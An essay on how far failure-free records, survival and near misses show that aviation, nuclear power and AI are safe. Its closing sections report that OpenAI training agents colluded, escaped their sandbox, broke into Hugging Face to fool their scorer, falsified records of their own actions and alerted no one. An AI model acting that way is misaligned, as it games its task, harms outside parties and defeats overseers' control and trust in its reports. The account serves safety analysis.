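John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2023) that engineers' tests and models could never have established the reliability that jetliners have since shown in service. In 1929, according to his review of a book on airline safety, commercial aircraft had 51 fatal accidents, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate there would now be more than 7,000 a year. Downer attributes much of jetliners' reliability to slow change. Manufacturers keep to proven designs and alter them cautiously, so most of what earlier aircraft revealed over huge numbers of flights, including their crashes, still applies to each new one. He doubts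 that other dangerous technologies can copy this, because few have been used so much with such similar designs.

His explanation fits what Littlewood and Strigini say about improving a product in small steps. If engineers change only a weak part and leave each version in service long enough to build a convincing record, they can reach a reliability that no single test could demonstrate. Even then, strengthening one part of a structure can shift strain to another part not built to bear it. In some large programs, repairs eventually do as much harm as good.

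Trial and error in aviation worked on designs that changed slowly. AI developers replace their models within months, often with models that have new capabilities. This difference weakens the comparison between AI and aircraft that LeCun and Mechanize make.

### Billions of harmless uses

Suppose an AI model has held three billion conversations and none has led to a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is one catastrophe per billion conversations. At that rate, we would expect 300 catastrophes in the next 300 billion conversations, and one would be enough to end civilization. So even if conditions stay the same, the record alone cannot show that the danger is small.

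A conversation tests whether a model would do serious harm only if the model could have done it. Most people would say the model is obviously too weak to cause a catastrophe, and they may well be right. In that case, its weakness explains why the conversations were safe, and the number of conversations adds little evidence.

A model has an opportunity to do grave harm when it has both the ability and the access to do it. For a more powerful model, the important question is how often it would take such an opportunity, and only the uses in the record that gave the model one are evidence about this.

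| Share of uses that are openings | Openings among three billion uses | 95% upper bound on harm per opening |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 30 | about 1 in 10 |
| None | 0 | no bound |

The record in the third row is consistent with a model that would do harm in up to one opening out of ten. At that maximum rate, the model would do harm about once in a billion uses, because openings are so rare. Suppose its successor has exactly the same inclinations but can also run computer systems without supervision, so that one use in 1,000 is an opening. The successor would do harm once in 10,000 uses, which is 100,000 times as often. In its first million uses, it would do grave harm about 100 times, even though the old record was accurate. Yudkowsky's example of a borrower who repays ten dollars but might not repay a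 billion makes the same point.

The inclinations could change as well, because developers train each model anew or train it further, so it may make more sense to count models than conversations. If a fault in training would make a model dangerous in every opening, a billion conversations with that model test only one outcome of training. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded all *n* times so far. An observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a company that has released ten models safely, the formula gives a one in twelve chance that the eleventh will fail. Developers do have other information, so this figure is not a forecast, but ten models are a small sample however many people have talked to them. The formula also applies only if the eleventh model resembles the first ten.

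Developers can create openings on purpose by putting a new model in a simulated company, giving it what look like real powers, and seeing what it does. This kind of testing is easier for AI than for aircraft, because a computer can run many copies of a test at once. Butler and Finelli noted that testing becomes feasible when a system makes decisions rarely and testers can run through them quickly. In their example, a system that handles one input a month needs only 16 days of testing if each test takes a tenth of a second, while a flight control system needs more than a million years. If 3,000 staged openings led to no harm, developers could put the upper bound on the chance of harm at 1 in 1,000 per opening of that kind. Whether that bound holds for real openings depends on whether the model can tell them from staged ones, and more tests of the same kind do not reduce this difficulty.

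The rule also assumes that people notice every failure. If they would notice only a fraction *d*, the bound rises to 3/(*nd*), so it is a hundred times higher if they would catch one failure in a hundred. This matters far more for deception than for crashes. Barnett and colleagues stress that users have not caught models plotting. That is good evidence that today's models do not often scheme clumsily in ordinary use, but it is much weaker evidence about scheming that users would not recognize, and almost no evidence about what a model would do with an opportunity that no model has yet had.

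The British nuclear rule suggests a more modest use of such records. A developer could claim only the failure rate that realistic tests support, then limit each model's access so that a failure at that rate would be survivable. But if one safeguard is a second AI that watches the first, the developer cannot simply multiply the two failure rates, because models trained on much the same data may well make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's 27 programs did.

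## Whether humanity's survival so far is evidence of safety

*Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old, and in that time no asteroid, eruption, disease or war has killed everyone. But if one had, nobody would be left to record it, so anyone who checks humanity's history will find no such catastrophe.

Nobody would be left to observe a civilization-ending catastrophe afterwards, but it does not follow that past survival is no evidence of how dangerous the past was. People often draw both conclusions without distinguishing them.

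In a hypothetical game of Russian roulette, one revolver has a bullet in one of its six chambers and another has bullets in five. A player picks a gun without knowing which it is, spins the cylinder, pulls the trigger and lives. The player could not have observed any other result, but the odds are now 5 to 1 that this is the safer gun, so it makes sense to keep it if the player has to go again. Survivors who keep their gun get through the second round 72% of the time, compared with 28% for those who switch.

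### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the historical record makes some hazards look rarer than they are, because no one could find a record of a catastrophe that left no observers. The paper calls these missing catastrophes the anthropic shadow.

Their simplest model covers one stretch of time, such as a million years. An enormous volcanic eruption happens in that time with probability *P*, and if it happens, humanity survives with probability *Q*. By Bayes's rule, the probability that survivors have an eruption in their past is

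*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

Ćirković and colleagues set *P*, the chance of an eruption, at 0.5 and *Q*, the chance that people survive one, at 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 have no eruption and still have people. The other 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of them. That leaves 550 planets with people, of which 50, or 1 in 11, have had an eruption. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. Ćirković (2007) had already published the same model and figure in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*.

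The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone. They expected the bias to affect estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and very strong solar flares. They expected it to be weaker where scientists have evidence from beyond the Earth, such as observations of explosions in other galaxies.

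The arithmetic is correct, and survivors do have fewer catastrophes in their past than the average planet. People disagree about whether survivors should correct for this when they estimate the danger.

### Jack, Jill and the barking dog

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks they should not. Thomas (2024) points out in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the calculation starts from a known chance of eruption and works out what survivors will find. A geologist has to reason in the opposite direction, from what she has found to the chance of an eruption. Thomas solves her problem by starting with an example about a coin and changing one thing at a time.

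Jacob flips a coin many times to find out whether it is biased. If 40% of the flips are heads, he should be confident that the chance of heads is close to 40%.

Now Jacob's dog Gemma watches him. Each time she sees heads, there is a fixed chance that she barks, but she stays silent throughout. Her silence would suggest that there were few heads if Jacob had not already counted them. Given the number of heads, the chance of silence is the same whatever the coin's bias, so he learns nothing more about the bias from her silence.

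The next example replaces heads with eruptions and a bark with the end of life on Earth. Jill, who lives safely on Mars, studies the Earth's geological record and finds that eruptions occurred at a certain rate and that none ended life there. Her evidence has the same form as Jacob's, but in her case a different outcome would have changed how many people ever exist. Thomas argues that this makes no difference, because nobody who estimates a coin's bias first asks how many people would exist if it landed the other way.

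Jack lives on Earth and has read the same record. Unlike Jill, he could not have discovered a fatal eruption in the Earth's past, but they know the same history and both know that Jack and Jill exist. The only other relevant thing Jack knows is that he is Jack. Whatever the chance of an eruption, he was as likely to turn out to be Jack as Jill, so he learns nothing about volcanoes from being Jack. He can therefore trust the observed frequency if Jill can.

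The dog example shows that much of the puzzle has nothing to do with observers. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) argues more generally that the same logic applies to any set of things when we are unsure how they were selected.

The 2010 paper also contains a more general model, and its formula supports Thomas. Suppose there are *N* periods, a disaster happens in each with probability α, and each disaster is lethal with probability β. The probability that observers exist at the end and find *k* disasters in their past is

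(number of ways to place *k* disasters in *N* periods) × α^*k* (1 − α)^(*N* − *k*) × (1 − β)^*k*

The last factor, the chance of surviving all *k* disasters, does not contain α. So the estimate of α depends only on *k* and *N*, unless people already had reason to link how often disasters happen with how deadly they are. The best-fitting value is *k*/*N*, the observed frequency with no correction.

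### Two effects that cancel

Survivors' histories contain unusually few dangerous events, yet survivors need not correct for this when estimating how often such events occur. Thomas explains why by separating two effects. Surviving for a long time is evidence that dangerous events are rare, which lowers the estimate. Given that people have survived, the frequency they observe is evidence that the true rate is higher, which raises the estimate. Together, the two effects bring the estimate back to the observed frequency.

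Suppose that geologists find one eruption in eleven periods, and that people survive an eruption one time in ten. The table compares a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption per period with a 1 in 11 chance.

| | If the chance is 1 in 2 | If the chance is 1 in 11 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | about 280 to 1 for the lower chance |
| Exactly one eruption, given that they survive | 39% | 9.9% | about 4 to 1 for the higher chance |
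| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% | about 72 to 1 for the lower chance |

The argument for the anthropic shadow uses only the second row. On that row alone, one eruption in eleven periods points to a true chance of 1 in 2, as the factor of 5.5 implies. But the first row outweighs it, and the combined ratio of 72 to 1 is the same as for a coin that landed heads once in eleven flips. Thomas compares the mistake to reading a medical test without asking how common the disease is.

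If an event always kills everyone, there are no survivable cases to count, and survival is all the evidence there is. Suppose a hazard has been present for 50 periods, and people want to know whether it ends the world with a probability of 1% or 10% per period. The chance of surviving all 50 is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605 at a risk of 1%

0.90⁵⁰ ≈ 0.00515 at a risk of 10%

Survival therefore favours the lower risk by about 117 to 1. Someone who began with even odds should now be more than 99% sure of the lower risk, and someone who began 100 to 1 in favour of the higher risk should now think the lower one slightly more likely.

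The same record barely helps distinguish one low risk from another. At a risk of 0.1% per period, the chance of surviving 50 periods is about 95%, so survival favours 0.1% over 1% by only about 1.6 to 1. Any failure-free record has this weakness, as the rule of three shows, and the anthropic shadow does not cause it.

### When somebody was bound to survive

Thomas gives another example that helps clarify the remaining disagreement. David looks for ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned almost nothing about the diet, since he would have found ten such people even if it were unhealthy. If he had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, he would have learned a lot.

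Humanity's position could resemble either version. If Earth is the only planet with life, its survival was not guaranteed, and observing its survival is like following ten young people. If vast numbers of planets face the same hazard, some will have survivors however bad the hazard is, and those survivors might be like David's centenarians.

How much this matters depends on how people should reason about their own place in the world, and there are two main theories. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, you should also treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses in which more people like you exist.

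Neither theory implies a shadow in the simplest case. On a single inhabited planet, a billion people live before a dangerous crisis and, if the planet survives, another billion live afterwards. The chance of survival is either 95% or 5%, and the two seemed equally likely beforehand. For someone born afterwards, both theories give odds of 19 to 1 that the chance was 95%. The self-indication assumption gives these odds because the expected number of people born after the crisis is 19 times as large if the chance was 95%. The self-sampling assumption gives them because survival is 19 times as probable if the chance was 95%, and half the people in a surviving world are born afterwards whichever chance is correct.

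The two theories give different odds when there are many planets and all of them face the same crisis. People born afterwards make up about 49% of everyone if the chance of survival is 95%, and about 5% if it is 5%. Survival is still good evidence for the higher chance on both theories, but the odds are now only about 10 to 1 under the self-sampling assumption, while they are still 19 to 1 under the self-indication assumption.

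The gap is far wider if nobody is alive to observe anything until the danger has lasted a long time. The nearest thing to a defence of the shadow since Thomas's paper concerns life on other planets. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a theory that combines the probability that a particular observer exists with random selection among observers. If observers arise on each of *N* suitable planets with probability *s*, the bare fact that we exist supports a hypothesis in proportion to

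1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*

which is the probability that observers arise on at least one planet. When *N* is large, our existence rules out only values of *s* so small that there would probably be no observers anywhere.

Brewer and colleagues apply the formula to the origin of life, but it also works with the survival chances from the 50-period example. Suppose observers appear only after period 50, on any planet that survives that long.

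| Number of planets | Chance of observers somewhere, at 1% risk | Chance of observers somewhere, at 10% risk | Likelihood ratio for the lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.5% | 117 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 40% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99.4% | 1.01 |

With a thousand planets, survival provides almost no evidence of safety. The factor of 5.5 also returns for survivable disasters, because observers on any planet would see them at the same frequency as survivors do.

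This defense of the anthropic shadow works only if there are many planets, observers appear only after the danger has had time to act, and all the planets share the same unknown level of risk. If instead half the planets have a 1% risk and the other half a 10% risk, nearly all the survivors live on the safer planets, and the odds that a given survivor lives on one are again 117 to 1.

It also depends on reasoning from random selection, which Thomas does not accept. Thomas thinks people in ordinary situations should match their confidence to the known chances and give little weight to what they would have believed if they hadn't known who they were. Thomas expects this view to be controversial. The self-indication assumption also has an awkward consequence, known as the presumptuous philosopher problem, in which a philosopher who accepts the assumption becomes almost certain that the universe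 contains many observers without any astronomical evidence.

Random selection also leads to the doomsday argument, which is about the future. Brewer and colleagues use a figure of about 50 billion people born so far. If the total number of people who ever live is 100 billion, a randomly chosen person is 1,000 times as likely to have any particular early place in the birth order as they would be if the total were 100 trillion. On the self-sampling assumption, this is evidence that humanity will end fairly soon. The self-indication assumption cancels this evidence by favouring the larger population to the same degree. This disagreement does not concern how to read the record of past disasters.

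### How rare natural extinction must be

Some researchers have tried to estimate natural dangers in a way that would hold even if the anthropic shadow were real. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that the Earth's survival does not rule out a universe in which a typical region is sterilized every 10,000 years, because we might live in a very lucky region. They instead based their estimate on when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

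If sterilizing events were frequent, most planets that formed late would be in regions that had already been destroyed, so nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time by the chance that their region would still be intact. They used this to calculate how likely an observer would be to live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. They ruled out an average interval between sterilizing events of less than 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and less than 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence.

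They needed this method mainly for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could observe it before it arrived. Other exotic disasters, by contrast, would leave visible gaps among the planets and stars. They also used the bound to set an upper limit on the risk from particle colliders, but stated that it does not apply in general to disasters that people cause with new technology.

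Thomas thinks the calculation behind the 2.5-billion-year bound leaves out good evidence. If we count the 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay here as an ordinary failure-free record, the 95% lower bound on the average interval rises to about 4.5 billion years. Vacuum decay is the hazard most likely to have a real anthropic shadow, since its unknown rate would be the same everywhere. Either bound makes the danger negligible over a human lifetime, so the disagreement hardly matters in practice.

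*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the age of our species to estimate limits on the extinction risk from ordinary natural hazards. If extinction happens at a constant rate μ per year, the chance of lasting *t* years is *e*^(−μ*t*). At an annual risk of about 1 in 14,000, humans would have had only about a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten. The paper therefore concludes that a risk above the first figure is almost impossible and a risk above the second is unlikely. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000.

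This method covers every natural hazard at once, including those nobody has thought of. It bounds the risk of extinction, but it is weaker evidence about the risk of a permanent collapse of civilization, because civilization did not exist for most of those 200,000 years.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the anthropic shadow could distort their result. They assumed that early humans had to take some further step, such as developing language or science, before anyone could study the record. If that step happens by chance, their bounds on the extinction rate loosen by less than a factor of two, however improbable the step is. This is because when extinction is frequent, the few species that become observers do so quickly, before something kills them, so they would look back on a much shorter history than ours.

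Humanity's survival record loses its value as evidence of safety only if becoming an observer takes a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Signs of modern human behaviour, such as art and advanced tools, date back as far as 164,000 years in parts of Africa but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing seems to have varied a great deal. Thomas argues that even if the time were fixed, they would not need to correct for it, because surviving long enough to become observers is itself evidence of a low extinction rate.

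They also checked the bounds against disasters and extinctions that had little bearing on whether humans would one day do science. Fossil estimates for mammals run up to about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which is a risk of about 1 in 556,000 per year for each species. There have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Both rates are well below the bounds based on the age of *Homo sapiens*, although the mammal rate is somewhat above the bound of 1 in 870,000 based on the whole genus.

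The eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago offers a more direct check. Ćirković and colleagues cite a hypothesis that it cut the human population to about 1,000, which would make it the kind of near miss that the anthropic shadow should hide. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point to archaeological evidence that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Most of the great apes also show no sign of a population crash at that time, although other species should have suffered badly if humans had survived only by extraordinary luck.

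### The nuclear age

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The anthropic shadow explains little of this record, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could observe them. If such wars were common, people alive today would probably have one in their past.

But the record is too short to be very reassuring. The table treats each year since 1945 as an independent trial with the same chance of a civilization-ending nuclear war.

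| Annual chance | Chance of getting through 81 years | Chance of at least one such war in the next 81 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | 99.98% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 95% |
| 1% | 44% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |

Survival so far is strong evidence against an annual risk of 10%. But it favours 0.1% over 1% by only about 2 to 1, although an annual risk of 0.1% would make for a fairly safe century and 1% for a very dangerous one. The years also differed from one another. Until 1949 only one country had nuclear weapons, and the size of the arsenals and the relations between the countries that own them have changed greatly since.

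More detailed evidence, including individual close calls, could change the estimate considerably. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recall that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would lead to human extinction, the lower of those odds implies an extinction risk that year more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. Kennedy's odds were a personal judgement and the one in a thousand is only an illustration, but the comparison shows that a long record of surviving natural risks is weak evidence about the danger from a new weapon.

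### Dangers that did not exist before

Human activity can also change the danger from a natural hazard. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that air travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed in one region. The record of past human survival is still somewhat useful here. Anyone who claims that a natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each year must believe that modern conditions have made the danger at least 14 times worse, or 870 times on the strictest bound.

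There is no such baseline for AI. For nearly all of human history, the chance that an AI would end civilization was zero, whether or not very capable AI is dangerous. Humanity's survival through those 200,000 years is equally probable on both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is one. The years since people began to use AI widely provide a little evidence of safety, but only to the extent that the systems could have done grave harm.

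The anthropic shadow does not support the pessimist here. If people one day live alongside AI systems that could kill everyone, their survival will be evidence of safety, even though they could not have observed their own extinction. Ten years of survival would favour an annual risk of 1% over one of 30% by about 32 to 1, as long as the systems stayed much the same and were not waiting for a better opportunity.

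## Precursors and near misses

A precursor is a real event that completes part of the path to a catastrophe and then stops. Precursors are usually far more common than catastrophes, and they leave people alive to study them. People can learn more from how far events progressed toward a catastrophe each year than from a count of years without one, which treats a quiet year the same as 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis. But each precursor is evidence both that something went wrong and that something else prevented the worst, so it is hard to say how worried anyone should be.

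### How an event becomes a number

Engineers who study reactor accidents use an event tree, a diagram that starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. Multiplying the probabilities of the branches along a path gives the probability of that path.

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, and most of its pumps need electricity. Suppose a storm cuts off the reactor's outside power. In this simplified tree, with invented figures, the fuel overheats only if all four safeguards fail.

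| Safeguard | Usual chance of failure | Chance after the first generator fails to start |
|---|---|---|
| First emergency generator | 1 in 20 | certain |
| Second emergency generator | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Pump driven by steam | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| Repair of the outside supply in time | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| All four fail | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

The last column shows how to score a real event in which the first generator failed and everything else worked. The analyst treats that failure as certain but still assigns the other safeguards their usual chance of failing, because they might have failed on another day. The score of 1 in 5,000 is the chance that the same event would end in damage if it began again with the same generator broken.

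The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) scores events at American reactors in this way through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. A committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 calculation of accident risks, recommended such work in 1978. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

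The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the agency scores events. If a reactor shuts down unexpectedly or loses power, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of damage to the reactor's fuel given what went wrong. If someone finds a broken part before it causes trouble, the analysts instead calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Generally, an event is a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

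Most precursors are undramatic. An NRC list for 2024 includes an emergency generator at the FitzPatrick plant that leaked oil when a gasket failed. A more serious case, similar to the example in the table, occurred at the Catawba plant in February 1996 and received a score of 2 in 1,000. A short circuit during a storm cut off outside power to a reactor, and one of its two generators could not supply its part of the plant for nearly two and a half hours.

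The Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio got a higher score in 2002 without having an accident. Workers found that acid in leaking coolant had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, and only a thin inner lining was holding the coolant in. If the lining had burst, pumps would have had to replace the lost water and then recirculate it from the bottom of the building. The analysts found that debris might have blocked the water's path and that the pumps might have failed too. The plant was therefore close to an accident against which its defences were weak, and the analysts scored that combination at 6 in 1,000, or about 1 in 170.

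A score can include only the failures that analysts think of and know how to model. Most of the NRC's computer models still leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts assess those separately and more roughly. Yet a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama has one of the three highest scores up to 2005.

### Three Mile Island and Challenger

Davis-Besse had already had an important precursor in September 1977, when a relief valve in the cooling system stuck open and let coolant escape. Misleading instrument readings made the operators think the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About twenty minutes later they realized what had happened and closed a second valve. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and it suffered no damage.

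An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, urged the company in February 1978 to tell its customers not to cut off emergency water in such a situation. The company had not done so by 28 March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The operators there made the same mistake. Their reactor had been running at nearly full power, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

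This precursor had revealed both the mechanical fault and the human error that would combine with it. Relief valves again failed to close properly at Davis-Besse in 1985 and at Turkey Point in Florida in 1986, and operators closed the backup valve both times. The NRC scored these events at 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, respectively. The industry had presumably learned to recognize a stuck valve by then, but only after a meltdown as well as a precursor.

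The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber seals, called O-rings, had failed in the cold. Engineers had found damage to O-rings after several earlier flights. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold, but their managers overruled them.

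The engineers had trouble making their case because damage had occurred on warm days as well as cold ones. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident showed the link to cold by including the flights without damage, which the engineers had left out. O-rings in these joints had suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would have been about 1 in 300. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) used data from before the accident to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic failure of these seals was at least 13% at Challenger's launch temperature of 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

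The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, criticized how NASA had interpreted the damage. On one flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius, and officials took this to mean they had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design did not allow for any erosion, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong, not a measure of the remaining margin.

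Both disasters had clear precursors, but anyone who looks back from a disaster will probably find some. The shuttle had hundreds of parts whose failure could have destroyed it, and many of them had problems on flights that ended safely. To find out whether precursors are informative, someone has to score them without knowing which ones lead to disaster, and include the ones that don't.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that analysts in the NRC's programme screened 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Of these, 262 scored above one in a million, and 26 scored above one in a thousand. One American power reactor melted down in those years. Nearly all the precursors therefore ended without a meltdown, as they should have if the scores were about right, because an event with a score of 1 in 1,000 should end without one 999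 times in 1,000.

Adding the scores gives a rough estimate of how many meltdowns to expect from the whole set. The published counts give only ranges, but they imply a total between about 0.4 and 3.6, which is consistent with the one meltdown that happened. This is a weak test because three events make up most of the total. If Three Mile Island is one of the three, the test is also partly circular.

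### Why near misses reassure people

People often feel safer after a near miss, which helps explain why they ignore precursors. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a mission's project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure, or a near miss, in which only chance prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and clearly lower after a failure.

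In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the same probability of failure felt less dangerous to those who knew. Seeing a system survive is some evidence of safety and might justify taking more risk, but these participants had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability.

Expertise does not seem to protect people from this effect. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes a follow-up with members of the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss bought less insurance than those who had not, and some bought none. They were also less willing to evacuate when a hurricane threatened.

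The effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. In an abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin say people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. The NRC's scoring rule guards against this mistake because analysts give no credit to safeguards that happened to work.

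March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, asked how organizations can learn from events so rare that they have seen one or none. They suggested studying each event in more detail, from several points of view, and treating near misses as histories that almost happened. But they recognized that the lesson of a near miss is not obvious. When a pilot avoids a collision, that is evidence both that collisions are a real threat and that pilots can avoid them.

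### False alarms of nuclear war

People disagree in the same way about nuclear close calls. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning system at the North American air defence command, and screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more, and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

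The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that American close calls were evidence that the nuclear system was more dangerous than its record suggested. Bruno Tertrais, a French defence analyst, argued in *On the Brink—Really?* (2017) that such episodes had seldom if ever brought the world close to nuclear war, and that this was due more to caution and working safeguards than to luck.

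Each stopped launch is evidence about both how often false alarms happen and how likely one is to lead to war. Suppose an analyst believes that a serious false alarm happens once a century and that one in ten would lead to war, which makes the annual risk 0.1%. She then learns that there have been five in 80 years, or one every 16 years, and that people stopped them all. The higher frequency alone would raise her estimate to about 0.6%. But if she was as confident in her "one in ten" as she would be after seeing ten alarms and one failure, the five successes should lower it to one in fifteen. Her new estimate of the annual risk is about 0.4%, four times the original.

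A colleague who already knew how common false alarms were, but not how they had ended, would start at 0.6% and come down to 0.4%. The same five events should therefore reassure this colleague and alarm the other person, even though both end at the same estimate. Much of the dispute about close calls may arise because people expected different things beforehand.

Five successes are also too few to show that the safeguards are reliable. Safeguards that failed 45% of the time would still stop five independent alarms in a row about one time in twenty.

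How people stopped each alarm also matters. In 1979 they compared the warning with data from other sensors, a check they could expect to repeat. In 1983 much depended on one officer's judgement, though his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. An event tree would give these safeguards different chances of working, but nobody has the test records needed to calculate how often an officer would report a false alarm as a real attack.

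### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, went to OpenAI to find out how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

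OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs were impossible to break into that way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some noticed they could leave messages for each other on a server that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

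Within hours the agents had worked out how to fake the proof for any exercise, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their records to see how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. They found login credentials left exposed on the internet, then used a malicious dataset to extract more from Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's report, they ran commands on 41 of the servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

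The break-in itself had precursors. According to OpenAI, agents in training began leaving each other messages in May. Late that month, an internal team noticed some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier message board, but they decided not to stop the test. The agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weakness they had used and resumed testing on 7 July, but the next day agents found another way to communicate. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

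### What the agents did and did not do

The agents completed several steps long included in scenarios of losing control of AI. They pursued an aim their developers had not intended, cooperated without permission, escaped from a closed environment, and took over another company's computers. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human. Agents also developed a way to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 7% of the records contained falsifications, although all those the investigators found were small tests.

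LeCun's explanation is that OpenAI designed its sandboxes badly. This accounts for the escape better than for the number of agents that joined the attack. But OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents, and the impossible exercises gave that model a reason to look for ways to cheat. The attack is therefore better evidence about models trained and tested this way than about AI in general.

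The agents came nowhere near causing a catastrophe. They were trying to pass a test, and the investigators found few signs that they aimed to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks. Hugging Face suffered no major damage, though 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out that the harm could have been far greater if the agents had chosen a more critical target with weaker security. No public evidence shows that they copied themselves elsewhere or set up a lasting hidden presence. But that part of the record is incomplete, because the investigation covered events only up to 13 July, and OpenAI reports that on 19 July agents gained administrator control of a cluster of its own research computers.

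Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. By then the attack had slowed, because many of the agents, including its main coordinators, had stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. The investigators do not know why. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July. It says the monitoring it uses in its products would have recognized the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it had not applied those safeguards to the test.

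Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, as saying the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra thinks another similar jump in the agents' ambition, cooperation and deceptiveness could lead them to set up a secret operation inside an AI company. They might then recruit more capable models and weaken the company's monitoring.

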